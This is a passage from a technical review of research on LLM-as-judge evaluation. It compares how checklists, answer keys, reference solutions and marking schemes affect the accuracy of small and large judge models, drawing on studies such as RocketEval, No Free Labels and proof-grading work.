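Wei and colleagues give most prominence to a different result, that Gemma-2-2B with RocketEval ranked 12 chatbots almost as people do. Its ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.965 with the human votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots. GPT-4o reached 0.979. Gemma put 62 of the 66 possible pairs of chatbots in the right order, and GPT-4o put 63.

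On individual MT-Bench pairs, however, Gemma-2-2B agreed with people only 57.9% of the time. The two results are compatible because a ranking averages over many responses. Suppose one chatbot gives a better response than another on every task, and a judge prefers the better response only 55% of the time. If the judge's errors are independent, it still has a more than 99.9% chance of favouring the better chatbot overall across 1,024 tasks.

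The ranking was also easier because the researchers picked 12 chatbots whose human ratings were clearly separated, from GPT-4 Turbo down to a 2B model. But averaging can't remove a consistent bias. In a larger comparison of 50 models, the models RocketEval misplaced most were from the Llama family, and the researchers suspect a bias towards or against that family's style.

Removing the probabilities lowered Qwen2-1.5B's agreement on individual MT-Bench pairs by 25 points, yet its rank correlation on WildBench rose slightly, from 0.62 to 0.64. How well a judge ranks models therefore reveals little about how reliable its single verdicts are. A developer can use such a judge to find the best of several models, but not to check whether a particular report is correct.

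The savings also depend on repetition. In the table, one test means judging a single chatbot's responses to all 1,024 WildBench tasks.

| Judge | Cost of 10 tests | Cost of 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no RocketEval | $34.00 | $3,400 |
| GPT-4o-mini, no RocketEval | $2.00 | $200 |
| Llama-3-70B with RocketEval | $15.10 | $1,224 |
| Llama-3-8B with RocketEval | $3.55 | $71 |
| Gemma-2-2B with RocketEval | $3.12 | $28 |

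Writing the checklists cost $2.87, and one complete test with GPT-4o cost $3.40, so using Llama-3-8B instead would save only about 14% on a single test. Over 1,000 tests, Llama-3-8B cost about a fiftieth as much as GPT-4o. GPT-4o-mini, a cheap hosted model, cost less than three times as much as Llama-3-8B over 1,000 tests, and for ten tests it was cheaper than any of the RocketEval judges.

### Generic and task-specific questions

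A user could write one checklist for all tasks instead of one for each. Wei and colleagues tried this with six fixed questions on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and detail. The fixed list lowered agreement with people for six of the 13 judges, including all four with 7 billion parameters or more. Llama-3-8B's agreement fell from 55.6% to 46.9%. The seven judges that improved had at most about 3 billion parameters, and most had started near or below chance.

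A small model that is asked whether a response is accurate has to work out for itself how to check. A generic checklist can work better when its questions are narrow. *CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for evaluating summaries and dialogue in which people divide a quality such as fluency into parts and write a question for each part. GPT-4o then adds variations and more detailed questions, and removes those that are redundant or irrelevant. This produces about 25 questions per quality, such as "Are proper nouns (names of people, places, etc.) spelled correctly?" The judge answers the same questions for every summary, and the summary's score is the share of "yes" answers.

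CheckEval raised the rank correlation between Llama-3.1-8B's scores and human ratings of summaries to 0.41, from 0.24 with G-Eval, an earlier method in which the judge gives a score on a numerical scale. Qwen2.5-7B's correlation rose only from 0.41 to 0.42. The qualities of a good summary vary little from one text to the next, so a fixed checklist loses less here than it does on arbitrary user requests.

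GPT-4o's additions accounted for little of the improvement. Without them, the average correlation fell from 0.48 to 0.46 on summaries and from 0.55 to 0.53 on dialogue. Most of the improvement therefore came from the human-written questions and from replacing the scale with yes-or-no answers. Lee and colleagues had also tried letting a model choose the parts, but found that it confused qualities such as coherence and fluency.

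Small judges also applied the questions less consistently than large ones. CheckEval raised Krippendorff's alpha on summaries from 0.05 to 0.67 among judges with 70 billion parameters or more, but only from 0.06 to 0.24 among judges with 7 to 9 billion. The small judges had the same questions, so their remaining disagreement came from how they read the summaries and answered the questions.

Generic questions can hurt strong judges too. Asgari and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 write ten general questions about whether a response stays faithful to its source, and had Claude Sonnet 5.5 apply them to responses that people had labelled. With no checklist, Sonnet passed 80.6% of the faithful responses and caught 88.1% of the unfaithful ones. When a response needed a "yes" on all ten questions to pass, Sonnet passed 41.2% and caught 95.0%. One question ruled out conclusions the source didn't directly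 support, but answering from several passages often requires a small inference, which the human annotators had accepted. When Sonnet was given the same ten questions as a single paragraph and gave one overall verdict, it passed 75.0% of the faithful responses, so requiring a "yes" on every question caused much of the drop.

### Answers inside the checklist

RocketEval's checklist questions are written for each task and can contain its answer. One WildBench task is to find, among other things, the stresses in the wall of a thin-walled cylinder with a diameter of 300 mm, a thickness of 2 mm and an internal pressure of 5 MPa. The tangential stress is pressure times radius divided by thickness, or 5 × 150 / 2 = 375 MPa. GPT-4o's checklist includes questions about whether the response uses this formula and whether it gives "the correct value of 375 MPa". A small judge can therefore check for the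 number even if it couldn't calculate the stress itself.

The prompt for writing checklists encourages this. It tells GPT-4o to include correct counts and values, and to ask whether a response contains a particular answer instead of whether its answer is correct. GPT-4o also has the reference response to take answers from. **The checklist is therefore partly an answer key in the form of questions.**

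Those questions counted for more when Wei and colleagues fitted the weights to labels. The cylinder checklist has seven questions, so equal weights would be 0.14 each. The two questions that state the stresses received 0.30 and 0.27, more than half of the total. In a medical case, the question that names the diagnosis, diabetic ketoacidosis, received 0.64 out of 1.

Another question in the same medical checklist requires the judge to do a calculation. It asks whether the response correctly calculates the anion gap (a difference between concentrations in the blood). The question includes the formula, sodium minus the sum of chloride and bicarbonate, but not the result, so the judge must find the three values in the task and compute 130 − (105 + 12) = 13. Based on the earlier experiments, a 1.5B model that answers with a single word is unlikely to do this reliably.

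Wei and colleagues did not measure how much of RocketEval's benefit comes from questions that contain answers. TICK, which Cook and colleagues introduced in 2024, works from the task alone, with no reference response, so the checklist writer has to solve the problem before putting an answer into a question. Zhou and Tan (2026) group TICK with RocketEval in *AutoChecklist*, a software library that reimplements several checklist methods, because both write a checklist for each task in one step.

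Zhou and Tan's trial of TICK reversed the roles in RocketEval. GPT-5-mini wrote the checklists, and the stronger GPT-5 applied them to 100 pairs of responses with known preferences. The preferred response scored higher in 75 pairs and lower in 10. The other 15 were ties, so even a strong judge can't always separate two responses by counting plain "yes" answers.

Furuhashi and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of answers. In one of their six styles, called Specify, GPT-4o considers possible answers to the task when it writes the questions. For the derivative of 2x² + 5x, one Specify question was whether the response correctly simplified it to 4x + 5, while the basic-style question was whether the response applied the right rule. On pairs of responses, Specify was the best style for GPT-4o and the 27B Gemma judge, but not for any of the small judges.

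This is weak evidence against putting answers in checklists, because most of the tasks had no single answer. The researchers classed 75 of 85 sampled tasks in the pairwise set as open-ended. When a user asks for ways to be more productive at home, for example, a strong model can only suggest what a good response might mention. Tests on problems with official answers show more clearly how much the answer itself helps.

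### Checklists from the judge itself

A small judge can also benefit from checklists written without help from a stronger model. In *Checklist Engineering Empowers Multilingual LLM Judges*, Mohammadkhani and Beigy (2025) had Qwen2.5-7B both write the checklists and judge the responses. In their method, CE-Judge, the model first summarises the main ideas of the task and of the response. It then writes two checklists, one from the full response and the ideas of the task, the other from the full task and the ideas of the response. Finally, it answers the checklist questions it considers most important and gives a verdict.

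With checklists, accuracy on reasoning problems in 11 languages rose from 64% to 77%, close to the 79% GPT-4o reached without one. On chat, accuracy rose from 72% to 75%, compared with 73% for GPT-4o. The method translates the texts into English before writing the checklists, which may explain some of the gain in other languages, but accuracy also rose on the English reasoning problems, from 67% to 77%.

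In CE-Judge, the model writes the checklists after reading the response, so they are not advance guidance, and each response requires several extra calls. With this method, a 7B judge closed most of its gap to GPT-4o on these reasoning problems without outside knowledge, so RocketEval's gains may not all come from what GPT-4o knew.

### Newer judges

RocketEval's judges all date from 2024 or earlier, and small models have improved a great deal since. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a search for a cheaper judge to use in training. Qwen3.6-27B, which scored responses for helpfulness, reached 84.0% on JudgeBench, while a 2025 judge almost nine times its size, with 235 billion parameters, reached 77.5%. Switching to a newer judge may therefore help more than writing checklists for an old one.

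Some judging has become easy even for small models. *ListQA* (2026) tests models on factual questions whose answers are lists, and scores each response with F1. It rescored 9,045 responses with three Qwen 3.5 judges, the smallest with 4 billion parameters, and compared the scores with those of the usual 120B judge. The scores typically differed by about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, the small judges were reasoning models, and the comparison measures only their agreement with the 120B judge.

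The finding about probabilities has held up in newer models. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested Qwen3 models on judging whether responses meet individual rubric criteria. On one of its two benchmarks, using the probabilities instead of the written verdict raised the 0.6B model's score from 0.37 to 0.58 (out of 1) and the 8B model's from 0.89 to 0.91. A probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity, reached 0.80 with the 0.6B model and 0.91 with the 8B model. Even the smallest model evidently holds more information about whether a criterion is met than its written answers show, although a probe needs labelled examples to extract it.

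None of these studies repeats RocketEval's comparison. Kev-4B has a large deficit on JudgeBench even with a checklist, which suggests that checklists still replace little of the reasoning needed for hard problems with definite answers.

The clearest 2026 evidence on applying a checklist comes from Asgari and colleagues, who used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus 5.5 to judge security reports. On a general 1-to-5 scale where only a 5 counted as a pass, Haiku passed 12.5% of the correct reports, Sonnet 56.2% and Opus 79.2%. With a hand-written checklist for each case, each model passed at least 95.8% of them. In a larger set of 4,806 individual checks, Haiku and Opus each gave the same answer as Sonnet at least 97% of the time.

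Haiku, the smallest of the three judges, is still far more capable than the models in RocketEval, and the checks covered facts that a judge could look up in an inventory. Within those limits, a specific checklist removed nearly all of the difference between a weaker and a stronger judge, whether the checklist was good or bad. When Opus wrote the questions, all three judges rejected nearly every correct report because the questions included requirements that weren't in the task.

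## Answer keys and reference solutions

Some of RocketEval's checklist questions contained the answer to the task. An answer key gives the judge only the answer, without the questions, so comparing keys with full rubrics shows how much of a rubric's value comes from the answer it contains.

### Grading Taiwanese examinations

Lin made this comparison on 24 open-ended questions from three Taiwanese national examinations. The questions cover eight subjects, from mathematics to civics, and are worth 1 to 25 points each. They ask for short answers, essays or drawings, and the models described the drawings in words. The frontier model GPT-5.6 Sol had extracted the rubrics, which contained the official answer and marking criteria where the examiners had released them.

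Six cheaper configurations, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 at low, medium and high reasoning effort, each completed an answer sheet and also served as judges. Lin added a sheet of official answers, which should earn nearly full marks, and an empty sheet, which should earn nothing. Each judge graded all eight sheets three times, giving 24 verdicts per sheet each time, for a total of 3,456 verdicts.

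With the full rubric, the choice of judge hardly affected the scores. The answer being graded explained 95.6% of the variance in scores, and the judge explained 0.2%. Most of the rest came from particular judges marking particular answers unusually high or low. Raising Luna's effort from low to high improved the answers it wrote by 0.143 of full marks, but changed the average mark it gave by only 0.001. Replacing the two most expensive judges with the two cheapest changed an answer's mark by 0.019 on average.

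As a check, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 also graded every sheet once, at the same three effort settings. Their marks differed from the cheaper judges' consensus by 0.030 to 0.039 of full marks. This is within the range for the cheaper judges themselves, which each differed from the consensus of the others by 0.023 to 0.042.

Lin then removed parts of the rubric for the twelve questions with the most detailed criteria. When the judges had the official answer but not the criteria, they were as consistent as with the full rubric (intraclass correlation 0.888, against 0.880). When Lin also removed the official answer, the correlation fell to 0.628 and scores rose by 7.4% of full marks.

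Only five of the questions had separated good answers from poor ones even with the full rubric. Without the key, the marks stayed just as spread out on the mathematics question and one civics question, where a judge could work out the answer itself. On questions where a judge could only check the response against the key, the spread shrank to about a third of what it had been. Removing the key also made reasoning effort matter. Luna's marks then differed from the full-rubric consensus by an average of 0.143 at low effort and 0.114 at high effort, so more reasoning recovered only part of what the key had supplied.

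These results fit the prediction that guidance helps most when it saves the judge from having to find the answer. They don't settle the main question, because the examiners supplied the answers and GPT-5.6 Sol only copied them out. The experiment shows that cheaper judges can grade with a correct key, but it didn't test whether a strong model can write one.

No human marked the responses, so the correlations measure agreement among judges, not accuracy. The only outside check comes from two added answer sheets, one blank and one copied from the official answer key. The blank sheet scored zero every time and the official answers averaged 0.990, but these are the easiest responses to grade.

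The judges are also "small" only compared with related frontier models. Luna and Sonnet 5 are recent and capable, and Lin notes that the study doesn't show how much weaker a judge could be. No condition worked for essays. The six writers' essays scored within 0.04 of one another both with a 26-level rubric and with no rubric. Either the essays were equally good or the judges could not tell them apart. Three of the twelve questions in the removal test were essays with no official answer, so the finding about keys rests on nine questions at most.

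### Answers compared with guidelines

Zhou and colleagues tested judges further apart in ability. Their guidelines raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's overall RewardBench score almost to that of Gemini 1.5 Pro without guidelines, but the results by subset were less favorable.

| Subset | Flash | Flash with guidelines | Pro | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 92.2 | 95.0 | 92.3 | Almost no gap |
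| Hard chat | 63.5 | 77.2 | 80.6 | 80% |
| Safety | 87.7 | 90.2 | 87.5 | No gap |
| Reasoning | 85.1 | 89.6 | 92.0 | 65% |
| Overall | 82.1 | 88.0 | 88.1 | 98% |

The overall share is high partly because it counts gains on chat and safety, where Flash was already as good as Pro. On the two subsets where Flash trailed Pro, the guidelines closed about three quarters of the gap.

The researchers used Pro to distill guidelines only for chat and safety, from 20 rated responses for each of ten subsets. For hard chat and reasoning, they used a single handwritten guideline for every task. The 4.5-point gain on reasoning therefore came without guidance from a strong model or any reference answers.

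A second experiment tests the kinds of help separately. It uses Vibe-Eval, a set of 269 questions about images, each with a reference answer written by an expert. Zhou and colleagues measured the rank correlation between each judge's verdicts and the average human rating.

| Help in the prompt | Flash | Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Guideline | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Description of the image | 0.32 | 0.35 |
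| Reference answer | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Reference answer and guideline | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| All three | 0.58 | 0.64 |

The reference answer helped most by far. The guideline, a single sentence, favoured concise responses if they were correct. It did not help Flash on its own, but it added 0.08 when combined with the reference answer. A likely reason is that Flash could not apply the guideline without a way to identify the correct responses.

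The human raters also saw the reference answers. A rater and a judge that follow the same reference answer will agree even where it is incomplete, so some of the improvement may come from using the same answers rather than from better judgement.

The researchers gave judges complete, human-written solutions to olympiad-level mathematics problems and compared the judges' verdicts on 136 pairs of responses with those of human experts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's correlation with the experts rose by 0.37 to 0.71. Flash and the 27B Gemma 2 did better with the solutions than any judge did without them.

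Much of that benefit probably came from the final answers. A simple program that checked only whether each final answer was right reached 0.60, and only three of the judges given solutions scored higher. A proof can't be graded by checking a final answer, so graders of proofs use marking schemes.

### Reading a correct key

A judge with a correct key can still give the wrong verdict. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, tested this with ambiguous questions that have several right answers. Half of the responses copied the reference exactly. The others gave only the first half of the answers, so they were true but incomplete. The judge had to say whether the reference supported each response fully or only in part.

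How often the judge recognised incomplete responses depended heavily on its instructions. Gemini Flash Lite, a lightweight model, recognised about 46% of them under a general rubric that mentioned completeness. It recognised only 12.5% when it had to list the claims in the response and check each against the reference, because every claim it checked was true. It recognised 74.5% when it had to list the claims in the reference and look for each in the response.

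The last instruction raised Flash Lite's overall accuracy from 69.8% to 86.8% and increased token use by 29%. Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger judge, scored 85.0% with the general rubric and 97.5% when it also worked through the reference. A better way of reading the answer key therefore made Flash Lite about as accurate as Opus without the instruction, and closed 61% of the original gap between Flash Lite and Opus with the instruction.

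Zhang had the judge split the reference into parts. The split doesn't depend on the response, so a strong model could do it once in advance, producing a checklist whose items contain the answers.

The size of the gain depends on how strict the standard is. Zhang made the incomplete responses by cutting the answer list in half, which creates exactly the fault that the best instruction tells the judge to look for. A reader who accepts a true but partial answer would disagree with many of the labels.

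### Keys written by experts and by models

MT-Bench supplies answers written by GPT-4 as keys to its mathematics and reasoning questions. The researchers behind *No Free Labels* (2025) checked 40 of these keys and found 15 of them wrong or inconsistent. One question asks for the area of the triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). GPT-4 set up the right formula:

area = ½ · |0·(1 − 3) + (−1)·(3 − 0) + 3·(0 − 1)|

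The middle term in the area formula is −3, but GPT-4 wrote it as 3. The 3 cancelled against the last term, so the key gives an area of 0 and explains this by claiming that the three points lie on a line. The correct area is ½ · |−3 − 3| = 3. A judge that trusts this key will mark every correct response wrong.

The researchers corrected the keys and added 160 business and finance questions with keys written by experts. Human graders then marked 1,200 responses as correct or incorrect. Five models judged the same responses with no key, with their own answer as the key, and with the expert key.

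The table gives Cohen's kappa for choosing the correct response from a pair. Kappa measures agreement with the human graders, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. The last three columns cover only questions that the judge itself had answered wrongly.

| Judge | No key | Own key | Expert key | No key, wrong itself | Own key, wrong itself | Expert key, wrong itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
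| GPT-4o | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| Phi 4 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.65 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.52 |

With the expert key, the 7B Qwen judge did better than GPT-4o without a key. But it closed only 57% of the gap between its own score without a key and GPT-4o's score with the expert key. When the judges marked one response at a time, the expert key raised Qwen's score from 0.24 to 0.63 and GPT-4o's from 0.47 to 0.68, so Qwen closed 89% of the corresponding gap.

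As with Vibe-Eval, these figures probably make the expert key look better than it is, because the human graders used the same keys and were told to treat each one as correct even if they noticed an error. One published key uses $550,744,248.99 for a property value that the question gives as $550,750,000, though this error doesn't affect the final answer.

The columns for a judge's own key show how errors in a model-written key affect grading. Using its own answer as the key raised GPT-4o's agreement with the human graders from 0.51 to 0.78 on questions it had answered correctly, but lowered it from 0.28 to 0.14 on questions it had answered wrongly. All five judges did worse with their own wrong key than with no key, although no single drop is large enough to rule out chance.

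A key's correctness mattered much more than its author. When the researchers used GPT-4o answers that people had verified as correct, most of the advantage of expert keys over model-written ones disappeared. A strong model can therefore write a useful key if it solves the problem.

Judging with a key also takes more than measuring similarity. The researchers replaced the judge with programs that picked whichever response was most similar to the expert key, in wording or in meaning. The best program reached 0.35, while the weakest language model with the key reached 0.50.

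### When the key is wrong

*No Free Labels* tested the effect of errors by editing the expert keys so that each contained a mistake that changed the final answer. Judges given these keys marked a large share of the correct responses wrong and did worse overall than with no key. Keys taken from unrelated questions did not have this effect, evidently because the judges could disregard an answer that had nothing to do with the question but not one that was nearly right.

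The judging prompt stated that the reference was always correct, so judges were in one sense right to follow it. GPT-4o occasionally overruled a faulty reference anyway, but the researchers never saw the other four judges do so. When one reference swapped the definitions of an annuity and an IRA, an American retirement account, GPT-4o pointed out the error and passed the correct response.

*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often judges overrule a key in this way. The researchers took questions from four factual question sets and replaced the true answer in the key with a false one. Some replacements were random names of the same type, and others were plausible wrong answers written by GPT-5. For a question whose true answer was the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon, the random replacement was Joyce John II, who was not a footballer, and the plausible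 one was Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper. They kept only false answers that all 13 judges had identified as incorrect.

Each judge then graded one response containing the true answer and one containing the false answer. Lee and colleagues count a verdict as correct when it follows the key, because they want judges to obey their instructions. But a developer who suspects that some keys are wrong would want judges to follow false keys less often, since every verdict that does so on these two responses is factually wrong. The table shows how often, in percent, five of the judges followed the false key on science questions.

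| Judge | Random false answer | Plausible false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36.2 | 78.8 |
| GPT-4o | 49.8 | 77.1 |
| Qwen3-30B, non-reasoning | 49.3 | 72.6 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning | 85.2 | 95.7 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 98.1 |

These judges resisted plausible false keys most often on science questions. On the other three sets, they followed such keys in 84% to nearly 100% of verdicts. A strong model's mistakes are usually plausible, so a judge will seldom catch them, even when it would have answered correctly without the key.

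Using a better judge does not protect against false answer keys. GPT-5 followed false keys almost every time, and Qwen3-30B followed them more often with reasoning than without. Model size made no consistent difference. On the science questions, asking GPT-4o to reason step by step made it follow plausible false answers more often and random ones less often.

A judge that overrules keys could also reject a true key that contradicts its own mistaken belief, which would defeat the purpose of guidance. A further test by Lee and colleagues suggests that this is uncommon. They took questions that a judge had answered wrongly and had it grade with a true key and with one containing its own wrong answer. Accuracy was nearly the same with both, probably because judges are less confident on such questions. Judges also resisted false keys less when the key named an obscure person or the question concerned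 facts that change quickly.

These experiments probably overstate the harm that a strong model's real mistakes would do. The planted errors affected easy and hard questions alike, but a strong model errs mostly on hard ones, where a weak judge is often wrong even without a faulty key. Without a key, Qwen 2.5 7B's agreement with the human graders was only 0.08 when it marked single responses to questions it could not answer.

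### How accurate the keys must be

Whether a strong model's keys help overall depends on how often they are right. Let q be the share of correct keys. Let a₀ be the judge's accuracy without a key, a_r its accuracy with a right key and a_w its accuracy with a wrong one. The keys raise average accuracy if

q·a_r + (1 − q)·a_w > a₀

which is the same as

q > (a₀ − a_w) / (a_r − a_w)

Suppose a judge always follows the key and compares final answers without error, so that a_r = 1. Suppose also that half of the responses are correct and that 60% of the incorrect ones repeat the key's mistake, the rate at which Kim and colleagues found two models choosing the same wrong answer when both were wrong. When the key is wrong, this judge fails every correct response and passes 60% of the incorrect ones. It correctly judges only the other 40% of the incorrect responses, so a_w = 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

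| Judge's accuracy without a key | Share of keys that must be right |
|---|---|
| 60% | More than 50% |
| 70% | More than 62.5% |
| 80% | More than 75% |
| 90% | More than 87.5% |

GPT-4 got 25 of the 40 MT-Bench keys right, or 62.5%. Under these assumptions, its keys would help a judge that is right less than 70% of the time and harm a more accurate one. The 60% figure comes from multiple-choice questions, which have few wrong answers. If no incorrect response repeated the key's mistake, a_w would be 0.5, and a judge with 80% accuracy would benefit as long as more than 60% of the keys were right.

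Model-written keys have met this standard in practice. In the experiment by Jayarao and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's reference answers made the non-reasoning 4B judge more accurate on mathematics and code. Wrong keys may partly explain why it was still less accurate than the same judge with reasoning. Models newer than GPT-4, which dates from 2023, make far fewer mistakes on questions like the triangle one, but developers also use judges on much harder problems.

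Average accuracy may not show which models a judge's errors affect most. Kim and colleagues found that wrong answer keys hurt stronger models the most. In training, where the judge's verdict is the reward, these errors would discourage correct solutions to the hardest problems.

*No Free Labels* recommends having people check the keys. Each question needs only one check, however many responses the judge will grade, and checking a key is often less work than writing one from scratch. The paper also reports that judges given their own answers as keys passed more of their own incorrect responses than of other models', and the gap was wider than with expert keys. Developers who use a strong model's keys therefore have reason to check them especially carefully when that model also wrote some of the responses.

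## Marking schemes for mathematical proofs

A judge has to decide whether each step of a proof follows from the ones before it, since an answer key can't establish that the proof is valid. Guidance written in advance is least certain to help here, because a valid proof may take a route the writer of the guidance did not foresee, and a polished proof may follow the expected route but contain one false step that is easy to miss.

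### What the judge receives

The judge's prompt contains the problem, the proof to be graded and up to two kinds of guidance, a reference solution and a marking scheme. The reference solution is a complete, correct proof. The marking scheme divides the points (usually seven, as at the International Mathematical Olympiad) among the steps of a solution, and lists arguments that earn nothing and mistakes that lose points.

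Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *QED-Nano*, print several schemes that Gemini 3 Pro wrote for training a small model to prove theorems. One problem fixes a natural number c and defines a sequence by a₁ = 1 and aₙ₊₁ = d(aₙ) + c, where d(m) is the number of divisors of m. For c = 3 the sequence runs 1, 4, 6, 7, 5, 5, 5 and stays at 5. The task is to prove that the sequence eventually repeats for every c. The checkpoints are roughly these:

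| Checkpoint | Points |
|---|---|
| State that d(m) ≤ m/2 + 1, or a stronger bound | 1 |
| Deduce that aₙ₊₁ ≤ aₙ/2 + C for some constant C, or that the next term is smaller whenever aₙ is large | 2 |
| Conclude that the sequence is bounded | 2 |
| Observe that some value must then occur twice | 1 |
| Observe that each term determines the next, so the sequence repeats from there | 1 |

A response earns nothing for asserting without proof that the sequence is bounded. It loses a point if it relies on d(n) ≤ √n for every n, which is false for small n.

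### A proof by another route

Suppose a response proves boundedness as follows.

Let m be a term greater than 2c. The c numbers from m − c to m − 1 are all greater than m/2, so none divides m. Therefore m has at most m − c divisors, and the next term is at most (m − c) + c = m. A term that is 2c or less has at most 2c divisors, so the next term is at most 3c. The sequence starts at 1, so no term exceeds 3c.

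The response then finishes as the scheme describes. It is a complete proof and deserves seven points. But it never states the bound in the first checkpoint, and it shows only that the next term is no larger, while the scheme requires showing that it is smaller. A judge that applied the scheme literally would withhold three points.

To award them, the judge needs reasoning that the scheme doesn't supply. It has to check that m − c is greater than m/2 whenever m is greater than 2c, and that no number between m/2 and m can divide m. It has to see that "no larger" is enough, because terms up to 2c never lead above 3c. It also has to recognise that these steps satisfy the first two checkpoints.

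Replacing "greater than 2c" with "greater than c" makes the same argument seem to prove that no term exceeds 2c. The altered response reads just as well, and its conclusion looks familiar because the scheme mentions 2c + 1 as a possible bound. But when c = 3 and m = 4, two of the three numbers below m divide m, and the sequence for c = 3 reaches 7, which is more than 2c. The scheme's warning covers a different false bound, so the judge has to find this error without help.

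### How much a marking scheme helps

Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, measured the value of each kind of guidance on 435 proofs. Three models (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) each attempted 145 problems from six competitions. Gemini 2.5 Pro used the reference solutions to write a marking scheme for each problem. Experts with competition experience used these schemes to score the proofs from 0 to 7, and were told to credit valid proofs that used a different approach. When two experts scored the same proof, their scores were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time.

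Eight models scored the same proofs. The table shows how far each was from the experts on average, in points.

| Judge | No guidance | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.63 | 1.86 | 1.35 | 1.53 |
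| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.95 | 3.19 | 3.19 | 3.21 |

The experts' average score was about 2.4, so a judge that gave every proof zero would have had an average error of about 2.4. Without guidance, the four weakest judges did worse than that, mostly because they gave far too many points.

The marking scheme narrowed the gap between most judges. DeepSeek-R1's error was 1.16 points larger than o3's without guidance, but only 0.23 larger when both had the scheme. With the scheme, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B were more accurate than o3 was without it. The scheme closed 89% of GPT-4o's gap to o3 without guidance, but only 61% of its gap to o3 with the same scheme. Llama's gap to o3 hardly changed, and even with the scheme it did worse than a judge that always gave zero.

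GPT-4o and Llama are the only judges in the table that are not reasoning models. This suggests that a scheme adds to a judge's reasoning more than it replaces it. However, these two models are also older than the other judges, so the comparison can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of general ability.

A reference solution alone helped much less than a marking scheme, and for DeepSeek-R1 it made almost no difference. It is apparently hard to use a correct proof to give a fair mark to a different, partly correct one. Adding the solution to the scheme lowered the error only for o3.

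Guidance helped judges find errors in polished proofs. Without it, o3 over-scored proofs that experts had given 0 to 2 points by an average of 1.7 points. It gave one proof of a Putnam problem all seven points and called it "essentially correct". With the solution and the marking scheme, it identified that a central inequality fails for some values and gave the same proof one point. Ma and colleagues inspected the 20 proofs on which o3's guided and unguided scores differed most, and found that 80% had sophisticated presentation but fundamental logical errors. o3 also often over-scored proofs for problems it could not solve itself, by an average of 1.4 points.

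With both kinds of guidance, o3 still graded some proofs too high and others too low. The researchers examined 50 proofs on which its grades were often far from the experts'. It sometimes rewarded a proof for following the scheme's structure even though the central claim was false. In other cases it marked down a proof that began with a failed attempt and then restarted correctly, whereas the experts graded only the final argument.

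### Changing the marking scheme

These results make the schemes look better than they are, because the judges and the experts used the same schemes. To see how much this mattered, Ma and colleagues gave o3 the reference solution and a newly written scheme.

| Guidance for o3 | Average error |
|---|---|
| Reference solution only | 1.33 |
| Solution and the experts' scheme | 0.96 |
| Solution and a new scheme by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.16 |
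| Solution and a new scheme by o3 | 1.20 |

The benefit of adding a marking scheme to the solution fell by more than half when o3 used a different scheme from the one the experts had used. It made little difference who wrote the new scheme. In reporting this test, the paper describes the original schemes as human, but Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote those too, so the test does not compare human and machine authors.

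Two fair schemes can divide the points differently, so some of the lost agreement may not reflect worse judging. The size of the loss still matters for the earlier comparison. The researchers tried the swap only with o3. Weaker judges probably depend more on the scheme, so their errors might increase more if they used a scheme that the experts had not used.

Two experts thought Gemini's schemes were good, each rating 35 of the 36 in a trial at least 2 on a scale from 0 to 3. Their main complaint was that many schemes gave points for merely stating a lemma or formula. They also noted that partial credit tended to follow the official solution. For one olympiad problem, the human scheme gave partial credit according to how strong a bound the contestant proved, by whatever method, while the generated scheme gave it for steps of the official proof. A model given only the official solution has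 little basis for deciding how much credit partial progress by another method deserves.

A developer can try to compensate through the judge's instructions. Ma and colleagues' standard prompt tells the judge to match the steps of an unexpected but valid method to checkpoints with the same logical role. A strict version requires the judge to follow the scheme and penalise departures. The standard prompt was better for o3, but the strict one reduced the average error of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 1.34 to 1.23 and that of o4-mini from 1.37 to 1.27. However, the strict prompt also made Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini worse at ranking proofs of the same problem.

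Qu and colleagues found that a smaller judge, GPT-OSS-20B, also had a lower error with a strict prompt than with a flexible one. They compared five prompts, all of which included the marking scheme, on 438 proofs that people had graded. The error was 1.21 points with the strict prompt, 1.43 with the flexible one, and 1.57 with the worst of the five. Their measure compares each score with the average for the same problem, so it doesn't penalize a judge for being uniformly harsh.

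Strict marking improves results on average when most proofs are poor and the judge is too generous. But it also makes the judge more likely to mark down valid proofs that take unusual routes, like the one above, and these errors will barely affect an average over mostly poor proofs.

The same researchers found GPT-OSS-20B nearly as accurate as the 120B version when both had the schemes, with errors of 1.19 and 1.16. This is weak evidence that the schemes made up for the difference in size, because they did not test either judge without them. Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the schemes, also produced the scores used as correct in this comparison.

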